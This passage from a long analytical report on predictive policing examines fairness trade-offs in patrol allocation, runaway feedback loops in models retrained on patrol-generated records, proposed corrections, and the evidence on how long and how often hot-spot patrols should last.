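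On the old data, this combination caught about 1.5 percentage points less of the city's serious violent crime than the moving average alone. That loss matters because hot spots catch only a small part of a city's crime. In the later field trial, the patrolled and control hot spots together covered about 1% of the city and had 166 of its 1,461 serious violent crimes, or 11%. A loss of 1.5 points would be more than a tenth of what the hot spots could have caught.

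The researchers also advise checking which kinds of neighbourhood each candidate model selects, to spot any that could contribute to over-policing. Their published comparison covers accuracy and dispersion but does not break down the selected neighbourhoods by race or income. A force that copied the test exactly would learn how often its patrols moved, but not whether they moved between neighbourhoods with similar residents.

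### Three districts and three patrol plans

Some of these measures conflict however good the model is. Suppose a city has one patrol car and three districts, which have 50%, 30% and 20% of its crime. In this simplified example, coverage is the share of crimes that happen in whichever district the car is in.

| Plan | Patrol shares | Police-to-crime ratios | Coverage | Gini of patrols | Gini of ratios |
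|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to crime | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1, 1, 1 | 38% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.67, 1.11, 1.67 | 33% | 0 | 0.19 |
| All to the top district | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each plan scores best on a different measure. Permanently assigning the car to the top district gives the highest coverage, so a force that judged its models by coverage alone would choose that plan and leave half of the city's crime without a patrol.

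The districts cannot have both equal shares of patrols and equal ratios of patrols to crime. If every district has the same ratio k, each district's share of patrols is k times its share of crime. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so k must be 1 and the patrols must split 50, 30 and 20 percent, matching the crime. Equal shares would give each district a third. Both criteria can be met only if every district has the same amount of crime, whatever software is used. Berk, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, notes in a paper on risk assessment that researchers have proved similar trade-offs between kinds of fairness, and between fairness and accuracy.

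The choice depends on whether people regard a patrol as a service or a burden. If it is a service, the proportional plan is better, because victims in the first district need more of it. If patrols mean stops and searches, and the districts have equal populations, law-abiding people in the first district bear two and a half times the burden of those in the third only because of where they live. Purves argues in *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* that a system can be unfair in this way even when its data are unbiased and it reduces crime. In his view, the benefits to a heavily policed community count in favour of the practice only if the community's members consent to it. A force would have to ask them, because patrol logs don't record consent.

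### What equal patrols cost in Indianapolis and New York

Instead of choosing between finished models, a developer can build fairness into the training. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, did this with a self-exciting model. Two of them had co-founded PredPol. They first worked out how much patrol each racial group receives:

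pₘ = average daily number of group m's residents in the hot spots / group m's residents in the city

The penalty adds up the squared differences between every pair of groups, and training then maximises fit minus penalty:

F = Σ (pₘ − pₘ′)²

maximise log L − χF

Log L measures how well the model fits past crimes, and χ sets the weight of the fairness penalty. Suppose 1% of the city's Black residents and 0.5% of its white residents live in the day's hot spots. The squared difference is only 0.000025, so the researchers had to set χ at 100 million for the penalty to matter. The model's inputs included the number of Black, Hispanic and white residents around each cell, so training could lower the forecast in places where a heavily patrolled group lived.

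They trained one model with the penalty and one without it on Indianapolis crimes from 2012, then used each to pick 50 cells a day in 2013. Without the penalty, Black residents received 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents received two to four times as much. With the penalty, patrol per person was nearly equal across the groups for robbery and car theft, but Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more than white residents for burglary and aggravated assault.

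The penalty greatly reduced accuracy, and PAI was 30% to 250% higher without it, depending on the crime. Both models selected the same number of cells, so for every 100 crimes in the ordinary model's cells, there were between 29 and 77 in the penalised model's. The penalised model was still far better than chance, with PAI values from 6 to more than 15.

This penalty pushes the model toward equal patrols per resident regardless of crime, like the equal plan for the three districts. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that it could therefore take protection away from minority victims. They consider the penalty better suited to places where biased arrests have inflated the records, and prefer the ordinary model where minority residents do suffer more crime. They leave others to determine which situation a city is in. They also report results for only one penalty strength, so the results show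 what is lost at near-complete equality but not at partial equality.

The first steps toward reducing racial disparity in police stops may sacrifice few predicted crimes. Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, gives the example of one area with 30 predicted crimes, where 90% of the people police stop are from minorities, and another with 28, where 50% are. Choosing the second area gives up two predicted crimes but greatly reduces the minority share of stops. After a few such swaps, the remaining ones give up more.

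Wheeler tested this on New York data with a program that picks the highest-crime areas subject to a limit on the expected share of minority stops. In almost all of the top 20 hot spots, minorities made up more than 95% of the people stopped, compared with about 70% of the city's population. Lowering the share to 80% meant choosing hot spots with about 55% as much crime as those chosen without the limit. He concludes that a more realistic goal for police is to avoid making existing disparities worse. Because his limit applies to stops, it is more relevant to the harm of over-policing than a rule about patrols.

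### Tests that found a smaller cost

Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024), in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, tested a way to reduce racial bias in ResourceRouter models from four unnamed American police agencies, and report almost no loss of accuracy. Their method measures how useful each input is to the model and how closely it correlates with race, removes inputs whose combined score is too high, retrains the model and repeats. The inputs it removed most often included the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and household income. When they tested the models on the last six months of data, which they had held back, accuracy did not change significantly for most types of crime.

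There are several reasons not to compare this result with the Indianapolis one. The researchers had added census data to the usual inputs so that the method would have more to remove, and removing information a model doesn't need has little effect on its accuracy. The procedure also stopped if accuracy fell by more than 10%, which limited how large a loss it could find. Two of the five researchers worked for SoundThinking, the vendor.

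Their accuracy measure, AUC, is also a poor measure of how well a model chooses where to patrol. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a cell and shift with a crime above one without, across the whole city. Suppose a force patrols 50 of 7,000 cells, and a cell where a crime occurs drops from 10th to 60th in the model's ranking. The cell loses its patrol, but its contribution to AUC falls by less than 0.01. A model could therefore get much worse at choosing the top 50 cells with hardly any change in its AUC.

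The biggest gap is that Einarsson and colleagues did not report whether patrols would have gone to different places. They acknowledge that calls for service might carry the same information as the inputs they removed, so officers would still go to the same places. If so, accuracy held up because the forecasts hardly changed. A force that buys a "debiased" product should ask for maps of the cells selected before and after debiasing.

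Wu and Frias-Martinez, whose neural network estimates how much crime goes unreported, found that smaller losses of accuracy tended to come with smaller gains in fairness. For property crime, fairness improved in 58% of comparisons in Austin and Chicago, where accuracy fell little or not at all, and in 92% in Minneapolis, where accuracy fell most. In the Baltimore simulation, racial fairness and accuracy were not correlated, but the simulation compared different models rather than the same model with and without a fairness rule.

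Another city can't assume that its loss of coverage would match any of these results. The loss depends on how segregated the city is, how unevenly crime is distributed and which kind of equality the force wants. A force can plot its own trade-off by training the model at several penalty strengths, and show the public how much coverage is lost at each.

### Do these measures tell us anything about people?

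In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) objects to judging algorithms by their statistical properties. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues that these properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Outcomes depend on the whole organisation that uses the algorithm, including the staff who act on its output and whether anyone can appeal.

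When judges in Kentucky began to use risk scores to set bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban ones, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. A test of the scores alone would have missed the difference between judges. Tests of patrol forecasts have the same limitation because they don't measure how officers behave when they arrive.

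Narayanan also warns that a passed audit can help a vendor for the wrong reasons. Companies that sell hiring software advertise their bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product can identify good employees. He thinks the acceptable size of a disparity is a political question that a mathematical definition of fairness can't settle.

These are good reasons not to treat a pass as proof that a system is fair, but weaker reasons to skip the tests, because a test can still rule a model out. If a model catches less crime than a one-year count and also has a wider gap in police-to-crime ratio between Black and white neighbourhoods, the force has no reason to prefer it to the count unless officers treat people better when they use it. Comparing the model with this baseline also addresses the complaint about hiring software, because it tests whether the product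 works at all.

Narayanan's position allows this use. He and his co-authors wrote in their textbook that fairness metrics are at best "diagnostics" that can alert people to discrimination in the wider system, and should not be treated as constraints to satisfy. On that view, a high police-to-crime ratio should prompt an inquiry into what officers are doing in the district. That view also counts against the Indianapolis method, which adjusts the forecasts until they meet a target for one metric. A city council could address the political question by setting the limits in public before the test, so that the vendor's engineers don't set them by default.

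### Does vetting change what police do?

The best evidence for testing a model against several criteria comes from Pittsburgh. Comparing models led the researchers to add a second model to the moving average, which spread patrols much more widely. No temporary hot spot had patrols more than 15% of the time. If police had used the moving average alone, without the experiment's weekly switching, some areas would have had patrols almost every week.

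But this was a single round of testing before the patrols began. Fitzpatrick and colleagues describe no case in which a later test led them to change or withdraw a model. It is also unclear whether a police force would have acted on the same results if its own analysts had produced them.

Narayanan gives one example of a British police force changing a tool already in use, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits changes like this to public scrutiny and the threat of legal action rather than routine checks. The example doesn't show whether officers then made different decisions.

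Nobody appears to have compared police forces that retest their models with forces that don't. The case for retesting on a fixed schedule therefore rests on argument, supported by simulations in which disparities grow over time. A force could start to provide the missing evidence by publishing, after each test, which limits the model failed to meet and how patrols changed as a result.

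## Retraining the model without reinforcing its own patrols

Police have to retrain a crime prediction model regularly because crime patterns change. But some of the new records used for retraining exist only because an earlier forecast sent an officer to a particular street.

People call a system "dynamic" if police retrain it on the latest records every day or week, change the recommended patrol areas often, or correct the records for where officers have already been. A force that only retrains the model can create a feedback loop, because each update adds the results of the last round of patrols. Changing the recommended areas spreads patrols out, but the model may still learn from lopsided records. Correcting the records deals with the cause, but hardly any published safeguards explain how to do it.

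### An urn with two colours of ball

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. They represented the crime database as an urn that holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each morning the police draw a ball as their forecast, put it back, and send the officer to A if it is red or B if it is black. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour, which represents retraining the model.

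The model's assumptions favor the software. Officers who visit an area find crime at exactly the area's true rate, so there is no bias in whom they search, and patrols don't deter anyone. At first, the database contains only crime that officers discover. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

Suppose the officer has a 0.5 chance of finding a crime on a visit to either area, but the urn starts with 80 red balls and 20 black ones. The expected number of new records each day is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B. The new records split 80/20, just like the old ones, so the forecast looks correct. On average, A will keep getting four times as many patrols as B, even though both have the same amount of crime.

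In any single run, the share of red balls shifts by chance before settling at a value drawn from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with 80 red and 20 black, the final share of red will probably be between 72% and 88%. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

Small differences in crime make the problem worse. Let λ_A and λ_B be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area, and p the share of patrols that go to A. The expected share of new records that come from A is

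pλ_A / (pλ_A + (1 − p)λ_B)

If λ_A is larger than λ_B, this share is larger than p unless all the patrols already go to one area. Each round of records therefore increases A's patrols, which then increase A's records. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%. In the long run, the second area gets every patrol, although its fair share is 52%.

However, the feedback loop can take a very long time to shift patrols. By a rough calculation from the same model, if both areas start with 100 records, the first would need over 100,000 records before the second got two thirds of the patrols. The shift is faster if the police delete old records, because those records slow changes in the split. If they delete records after 100 days on average, the second area would get two thirds of the patrols after about two years, compared with about seven years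 if they keep records for a year on average. These figures leave out chance, which can move the split much faster when there are few records.

The researchers also ran the urn model on data from Lum and Isaac's Oakland drug study. One area had 609 recorded drug incidents and another had seven, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. If patrols were proportional to drug use, the officer would go to the first area 61% of the time. In the simulation, the officer's share of visits to that area rose to 100% over 1,000 days.

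### Discounting what patrols find

To correct the loop, Ensign and colleagues add a second draw. When the officer finds a crime, the police draw another ball and add the new record only if the two balls have different colours. If 80% of patrols go to A, this drops 80% of the crimes found there and 20% of those found in B. On average, this is the same as multiplying the number of crimes found in each area by the other area's share of patrols.

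| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patrols | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of finding a crime on a visit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected new records a day | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Weight (the other area's share of patrols) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected records after weighting | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The new records split evenly, so the patrols gradually move from 80/20 towards 50/50. The same method works when crime rates differ. The weighted records are p × λ_A × (1 − p) for A and (1 − p) × λ_B × p for B. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so their ratio is λ_A to λ_B.

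The researchers then tested the correction on PredPol's published algorithm, retrained each day on the previous 180 days of records. The uncorrected forecasts fluctuated wildly across 300 simulated years, while the corrected ones were very noisy but stayed around the right split. The correction changes only the input records, so a police force could apply it to a product whose code is secret. Vedege's master's thesis, *Feedback loops and bias in machine learning algorithms for predictive policing* (2025), combined a similar correction with a fairness penalty. The combination reduced feedback loops in a PredPol-style model but also made it less accurate.

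In the example, the correction keeps only 0.16 of every 0.50 records and discards the other 68%, which would be very damaging for a rare crime. An alternative is to keep every record and divide it by the area's share of patrols. This gives 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5 for A and 0.10 / 0.2 = 0.5 for B, which are the true rates. But in an area with 1% of the patrols, a single find would count as 100, so one chance discovery could swing the forecast.

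Neither version works for an area that gets no patrols, because there are no finds to weight. The officer in the urn model always has some chance of visiting either area, but a real force that patrols only the 50 top-ranked boxes has no chance of visiting the others. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that very small patrol probabilities could cause technical problems in a city with many areas.

The correction also adjusts only for how often officers visit, not for what they do when they arrive. Suppose A and B have equal crime, but officers search more people in A and find a crime on 50% of visits there, compared with 25% in B. After weighting, A has 0.08 records a day and B has 0.04, so A will still get twice as many patrols as B. The researchers say their solution may fail when discoveries don't follow true crime rates. Adjusting for patrol time can't remove the effect of searching people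 more readily in some districts, so a police force that does this has to change how it searches.

### What changes when victims report crimes

A victim can report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby, so reported crime weakens the loop. In the urn model, let w be the weight that the police give to officer-discovered crime and 1 − w the weight they give to reported crime. Assume that victims in both areas report crimes at the same rate. A's share of patrols, x, settles where it equals A's share of new records:

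x = [wxλ_A + (1 − w)λ_A] / [wxλ_A + w(1 − x)λ_B + (1 − w)(λ_A + λ_B)]

The terms with w represent discoveries, which depend on where the patrols go, and the terms with 1 − w represent reports, which arrive from both areas every day. Solving the equation for areas with crime rates of 10% and 11% gives these long-run shares.

| Weight on officer-discovered crime | Share of patrols for the area with the 10% rate |
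|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

The correct share is 47.6%. Ensign and colleagues rightly stress that reported crime can't remove the loop entirely, but at equal weights the remaining error is only about one percentage point. The error is larger when crime rates differ more. For the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, the formula gives the first area 60% of patrols instead of 57%. Even so, a force that relies mainly on victims' reports is at much less risk from this loop than one that relies on drug arrests.

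This result depends on the assumption that reporting rates are equal. The European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency simulated unequal rates in *Bias in algorithms* (2022). When one area's reporting rate was more than double the other's and actual crime levels were nearly equal, the area with less crime ended up with most of the patrols. A force that relies on victims' reports therefore still has to correct for uneven reporting.

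A force that trains its model on both victims' reports and crimes its officers discover should apply the discount only to the discovered crimes. Victims' reports don't increase with each patrol visit, so discounting them would direct patrols away from places where people had asked for help. The force therefore needs to record how it learned of each crime and where its patrols went.

### 300 simulated days in Baltimore

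*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) replaced the two invented areas with a real city, Baltimore, and treated its crime records as a complete list of the crimes that happened. Starting on 1 January 2019, a model decided each day where to put officers. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, two had a 75% chance, and so on. The police added the detected crimes to their data, which the model used to place officers the next day.

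The simulation ran for 300 days, 20 times in each of eight settings. The settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and the data used (detected crimes alone, or detected crimes plus a random 40% of all crimes to represent victims' reports). The researchers compared PredPol's self-exciting model with two density maps. One map used only the past month of crime, while the other, like PredPol, used a year or more.

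PredPol was the most accurate model on average in seven of the eight settings, with accuracy measured as the share of crimes that officers detected. It was also usually the fairest on average, with the smallest gap in average police-to-crime ratio between Black and white neighbourhoods in six settings and usually the most even spread of patrols across individual neighbourhoods. But the trend over the 300 days was less favourable.

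| Number of settings, out of eight | PredPol | Long-memory density map | One-month density map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest between neighbourhoods, on average | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fairness between neighbourhoods got worse over time | 8 | 3 | 6 |

The accuracy ranking also changed. PredPol was the most accurate in four settings on the first day, but by the last day the long-memory density map was ahead in six. A force that tested these models for a week could reasonably choose PredPol and have the worse system a year later. This is a good reason to repeat the comparison after patrols have begun to affect the records.

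When the models used all types of crime, patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. Eight of the ten neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed were mostly white, including Canton and Mount Vernon. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its patrols tended to drift towards Black neighbourhoods, and Downtown was the only white neighbourhood among the ten most often over-policed. Black neighbourhoods still had more police on average in most of the simulations. A city therefore can't assume that it knows which residents a feedback loop will affect, or that the loop will affect the same residents if the city changes the target crime.

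A narrowing racial gap can also be misleading. In every setting where the gap narrowed, patrols had begun by favouring one group and were drifting towards the other. If the drift continued, the gap would close and then reopen with the groups reversed. An auditor who saw only the narrowing would wrongly conclude that the problem was going away.

The simulation is limited by its single citywide reporting rate and its assumption that patrols deter no one, which kept the number of crimes the same wherever officers went. It also had no setting with the feedback switched off. Real crime in Baltimore moved around during those 300 days, so some of the drift may have come from changes in crime instead of the feedback loop.

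### Is the data or the model to blame?

Some researchers blame feedback loops on the crime records and others on the choice of model. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) blame the model in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*. They scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 cells, so the city had no real hot spots. Police recorded a baseline of about 30% of crimes everywhere, and a higher share where the forecast was high. With a version of PredPol's algorithm, police patrolled some cells heavily and neglected others, and the feedback loop was visible by the tenth day.

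But when they removed the records that patrols generated, the same algorithm correctly treated the crime as random. When patrols added little to what the police would have recorded anyway, the cells did not separate into two groups. The Baltimore researchers point out that removing the patrol-generated records changed the data but not the model, which undermines the claim that the model was the cause.

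The random city was also unrealistic. In one run it had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every cell, whereas Pittsburgh had about 50 serious violent crimes a week across some 7,000 cells. When Chapman and colleagues used more realistic crime numbers based on British police data, the loop was weaker, but the recorded crimes also bore little relation to the true ones. They call this result inconclusive about feedback.

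FRA found stronger evidence that the choice of model matters. It simulated two areas with equal crime and an initial 80/20 split of patrols. When it allocated patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 80/20. When it used naive Bayes, a simple machine-learning method, one area had all the patrols after about 40 weeks. When it ran naive Bayes ten times from an equal split, random variation led to all the patrols being permanently in one area in five runs and in the other area in the other five.

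The Baltimore results also suggest that the model affects how fast a feedback loop develops. PredPol and the long-memory density map had the same amount of data, but PredPol gives more weight to recent crimes, and its patrols usually became uneven faster. The type of data also had an effect, since switching from all crimes to assaults could reverse the direction of the drift.

*FairSense* simulated 105 versions of a city in which a self-exciting model picked 50 hot spots to patrol. Police discovered 80% to 100% of crimes in the hot spots and 20% to 50% elsewhere, depending on the version. The average gap in over-policing between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% over the simulation. The discovery rate outside the hot spots explained 69% of the variation in how much unfairness grew, while the rate inside them explained about 5%.

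This suggests that making crimes easier to report across the city is more useful than fine-tuning how officers record them in hot spots. But every version used the same kind of model and the same number of hot spots, so the study doesn't show whether a different model or a longer list would have mattered more. The researchers also did not check the simulation against a real police force. They say that testing every version on the street would be "extremely challenging (and ethically questionable)".

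A force can prevent the loop without settling the argument. The loop depends on patrols that create records, a model that learns from them, and a rule that sends more patrols to places with more records. Police can weaken any of the three, but it is usually easiest to stop the model from learning from records created by patrols it directed.

### When patrols work and the police leave

In all of these simulations, patrols find crimes but never prevent them. If patrols do prevent crime, their success can lead to under-policing. When officers deter robberies at a corner, victims report fewer of them, the forecast falls and the officers go elsewhere. The robbers may then return to a corner that the software rates as safe. Engineers call this a balancing loop because each change sets off a response that counteracts it.

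Suppose a corner has ten robberies a month without patrols and four with them, and the force patrols any corner with a forecast of at least six. If the forecast is last month's total, the force patrols the corner every other month. Each month without patrols has six robberies that patrols would have prevented.

Basing the forecast on a longer period of data makes patrols start and stop less often, but each switch takes longer to reverse. If the forecast is the average of the past 12 months, it stays at six or above for the first nine months of patrols, then falls to 5.5 and the patrols stop. Robberies go straight back to ten a month, but the average takes four months to reach six again because it still includes many of the quiet months. The corner has 24 extra robberies before the officers return.

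To avoid this, the model should forecast how much crime a place would have without patrols. If patrols prevent a share e of crimes, an analyst can divide the recorded number by 1 − e. In the example, e is 60%, so four recorded robberies become 4 / 0.4 = 10, and the corner keeps its patrols.

Nobody knows precisely what proportion of crime patrols prevent (e). The Pittsburgh trial is one of the better sources, and its estimated effect on serious violent crime ranges from a 45% reduction to a 2% increase. Where four crimes were recorded with patrols, there could therefore have been anywhere from 3.9 to 7.3 without them. Overestimating e would keep officers at a corner that no longer needs them. This is the same censoring problem that affects domestic abuse predictions.

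The two loops require opposite corrections. Patrols increase the number of crimes that officers discover, so the analyst should adjust those counts downward in heavily patrolled places. The counts of burglaries and robberies reported by victims should be adjusted upward there, because patrols reduce them. A force that discounted every record from heavily patrolled areas would make the second problem worse by taking officers away from the places where they had prevented the most crime.

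### Longer memories, random patrols and cooling-off periods

The Baltimore results give some support for training on data from a longer period. Fairness between neighbourhoods changed most slowly with the long-memory density map in six of the eight settings. But that map was also the least fair between Black and white neighbourhoods in most settings, so slow change can preserve an unfair starting point. In the urn model, a longer memory delays the feedback loop but does not change its final result. A longer memory also makes the forecast slower to show temporary hot spots and keeps records from periods of unlawful policing in use for longer.

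FRA recommends regularisation, a mathematical limit that stops a model from producing extreme forecasts. A simple version would cap any one district at, say, 30% of the patrols. FRA reports some success with such methods in its simulations, while correcting only the historical records did not seem very effective. But a cap can also leave too few patrols in a district that really has 40% of the city's crime. The limit has to be loose enough to keep the forecasts useful.

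Purves and Jenkins suggest "scrambling" the recommendations by adding a random element, so that officers see a changing selection of the high-risk boxes. If the top 50 boxes average 0.020 crimes a day and the next 50 average 0.015, a force that picks 50 of the 100 at random will patrol boxes averaging 0.0175, an eighth less than the top 50. Purves and Jenkins think such a loss may be worthwhile if scrambling improves relations with residents.

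Scrambling patrols among high-risk boxes gives police no information about the boxes that the model ranks low. To get it, they have to send some patrols to places chosen at random from the whole city. Purves and Jenkins note that this trade-off resembles the multi-armed bandit problem in mathematics, in which a gambler has to choose between playing the slot machine that has paid best so far and trying others that might pay more.

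In a city with thousands of small cells, a force would learn very little from random patrols. If it has 50 patrols a day and sends five of them to random cells out of 7,000, the average cell will have a random patrol once every 1,400 days, or nearly four years. The force would learn more by choosing districts at random and patrolling each long enough to compare them. A model that uses only victim-reported crime doesn't need random patrols to collect records, because reports already come in from cells without officers.

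Randomness may be most useful for measuring deterrence. Each day, the force could pick five of its top 50 boxes at random, leave them without a forecast patrol, and compare reported crime there with the other 45. Over many months, this would give an estimate of how much crime the patrols prevent. The force needs that estimate to correct the falling forecasts. Pittsburgh's weekly switching between halves of each police zone allowed this kind of comparison, although the researchers used it to evaluate the programme, not to retrain the model. However, residents of the chosen boxes would lose a patrol that might have protected them that day.

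The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, whom Purves and Jenkins discuss, offers another argument for random patrols. He argues that some groups may respond less to the threat of police than others, perhaps because they have fewer alternatives to crime. Suppose moving ten patrols to a poor district prevents two crimes there but allows three more in the richer district they left. Crime would rise overall, even though the forecast correctly identified the district with more crime. The argument depends on how people respond to patrols, and Purves and Jenkins don't cite any measurements of that for patrols directed by forecasts.

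They also propose applying a penalty to areas that police have recently patrolled, to give each area a cooling-off period. The penalty would fade with time and with distance from the earlier patrol. Suppose there is one patrol a day, and the forecast is 0.05 crimes a day for box A and 0.04 for box B. Each patrol lowers a box's score by 0.02 the next day, and the reduction halves each day after that. The patrol goes to A on the first day. On the second, A's score is 0.03, so the patrol goes to B, and it alternates between them from then on. If the reduction starts at only 0.004, A's score never falls below 0.042, even as reductions from successive patrols add up, so A gets the patrol every day and the penalty has no effect.

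The size of the cost therefore matters a great deal. Purves and Jenkins say police should tune it to keep the deterrent effect of patrols, but they don't suggest a value. They would also let a confident forecast of serious crime override the cost. This exception could restore the feedback loop, because a model trained on its own patrol records will make its most confident forecasts for the boxes with the most of those records. The exception would be safer if it depended only on crimes that victims reported.

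A fading cost also changes only the list of patrols and leaves the inflated records in the database, so the original pattern would return if a new commander switched the cost off. Purves and Jenkins suggest a more direct solution, which is to keep records from recommended patrols out of the training data. They note that these records may have some predictive value and can help check whether the forecasts were right. A force can still use them for that check without retraining the model on them.

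### Has anyone tested the remedies on real patrols?

None of these studies field-tested a remedy for feedback loops. A mathematical proof and simulations support the correction for officer discoveries, but the proof applies only under the urn model's assumptions. Simulations also support longer data windows and limits on extreme forecasts. Purves and Jenkins offer only arguments for random patrols and the fading cost.

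There is also little field evidence about how strong the feedback loops are. Chapman and colleagues discuss an analysis of arrests from a Los Angeles trial that compared the algorithm's maps with an analyst's. The analysis concluded that predictive policing did not lead to biased arrests. However, it covered burglary and car crime, for which victims' reports matter more than officers' discoveries, and it did not examine how patrols became concentrated after long use. It is therefore weak evidence about a system that learns from drug arrests for several years.

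A police force could test a correction without reducing any district's patrol hours. It could divide the city into matched pairs of districts, then retrain the model in the usual way for one district in each pair and on corrected records for the other. Only the distribution of patrols within each district would change. After a year or two, the force could compare how concentrated the patrols had become and how many crimes victims had reported. It would also need a victim survey, because a fall in reports could mean either that patrols had prevented crime or that residents had stopped calling the police.

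## Limiting how much policing a forecast triggers, and of what kind

Even a carefully retrained model only produces a list of places. The police force still sets the amount of policing by deciding how many of them to patrol, how long officers stay, how often they return and how many weeks the patrols continue. It also decides what officers may do there, which largely determines whether residents experience the policing as protection or harassment.

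A police force with limited staff has to choose which part of the patrol dose to reduce. Visiting 50 boxes three times a day for 15 minutes each time takes 37.5 hours of patrol a day, not counting travel. If the force has only 25 hours, it can visit 33 boxes, make two visits instead of three, or cut each visit to ten minutes.

A limit on patrol minutes means little if the target areas are too large. Wheeler's web page *Youtube interview with Manny San Pedro on Crime Analysis and Data Science* describes 54 official target areas in Dallas that covered about 65 square miles, or 20% of the city. The average area was as large as 134 boxes of 500 by 500 feet. A 15-minute visit spread evenly over such an area would give each box about seven seconds.

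Wheeler suggests using police costs to decide which places should get the most intensive patrol. If a force spends $1 million on labour dealing with crime at one location, and a full-time officer there would cut crime by 20%, the savings would roughly cover the officer's salary. Most of the hot spots he found in Dallas would probably fail this test. The test is useful for limiting intensive patrol, but it leaves out victims' losses and the burden of patrols on residents.

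### Where the 15-minute rule comes from

The usual advice that officers stay at a hot spot for about 15 minutes comes from a 1995 study by the criminologist Christopher Koper. He used data from a Minneapolis trial, which Sherman and Weisburd (1995) describe in *General deterrent effects of police patrol in crime "hot spots"*. Police roughly doubled patrols at 55 of 110 hot spots for a year, while observers watched for 7,542 hours.

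Koper studied residual deterrence, the effect that keeps a hot spot quiet after officers leave. For each patrol visit, he measured the time from the officers' departure to the next crime or disorderly behaviour. He then compared visits of different lengths using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment.

Longer visits were followed by longer quiet periods, up to a point. A stop had to last about ten minutes to do significantly better than driving through. The best length was roughly 11 to 15 minutes, after which extra minutes added less and less. According to figures from the Police Foundation (2015), an American research organisation, that police trainers often repeat, the chance of crime or disorder in the next half hour was 15% after a drive-through and 4% after a stop of 10 to 16 minutes.

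If the longer visits caused that whole difference, 100 of them would take about 22 hours and prevent 11 incidents, many of which would be disorder rather than serious crime. But nobody assigned visit lengths at random. Officers may stay longer on a quiet evening and leave early when trouble starts nearby. Short visits would then be followed by more crime even if their length had no effect.

Like the police-to-crime ratio, the curve doesn't measure harm, because Koper studied officers' presence regardless of what they were doing. The curve flattens after 15 minutes because a longer stay adds little deterrence, which doesn't mean that over-policing begins at that point. Limiting the length of each visit also doesn't limit the total time police spend on a block. The Police Foundation recommends a visit at least every two hours, and 15-minute visits at that rate would add up to three hours of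 policing on one block over a full day.

### Fewer long visits or more short ones?

Most later trials could not test the curve because they compared 15-minute visits with ordinary policing rather than with visits of another length. Williams and Coupe (2017), in *Frequency Vs. Length of Hot Spots Patrols*, compared two visit lengths directly at seven hot spots in Birmingham, England. Each day they randomly assigned all seven to either nine five-minute visits or three 15-minute visits, keeping the planned total at 45 minutes.

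Officers delivered much less than this. On "short" days each hot spot received about five visits of five minutes, and on "long" days about two and a half visits of just under ten minutes. The totals were nearly equal, at 26 and 24 minutes, so the comparison still worked, although the longer visits lasted about ten minutes instead of 15.

The trial recorded only 62 incidents of street crime and anti-social behaviour, 30 on the 43 days of short visits (0.70 per day) and 32 on the 57 days of long visits (0.56 per day). The rate was about 20% lower on the days of long visits, but that difference is well within the range of chance if each day is counted once. Williams and Coupe report it as statistically significant, but their published test result matches a calculation that counts each day seven times, once for every hot spot, even though the averages are for all seven together. The true effect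 of longer visits could be anything from halving the incidents to increasing them by about a third.

*Short infrequent police stops maximize crime-free time at street segments* (2025), the newest study, contradicts part of the standard advice. Vandeviver and colleagues analyzed 21,581 GPS-tracked police stops and 45,987 citizen-reported crimes in Antwerp, Belgium, during 2019. They found that visits of 6 to 15 minutes, once every 24 hours, were associated with the longest crime-free periods, even on the streets with the most crime. Longer or more frequent visits brought diminishing returns.

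This finding favors lighter patrols, but the study is observational. Police tend to return to a street when they expect more trouble there, which would make frequent visits look ineffective. The data also cover more street segments (25,844) than stops, so the evidence on several visits a day must come from a small minority of streets.

A force could reasonably set a maximum of 15 minutes per visit, since no study found much benefit from staying longer. The evidence doesn't show how often officers should return. The curve also may not apply to temporary hot spots, because the Minneapolis hot spots had been busy for a long time. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) raises this doubt about forecasts that change daily.

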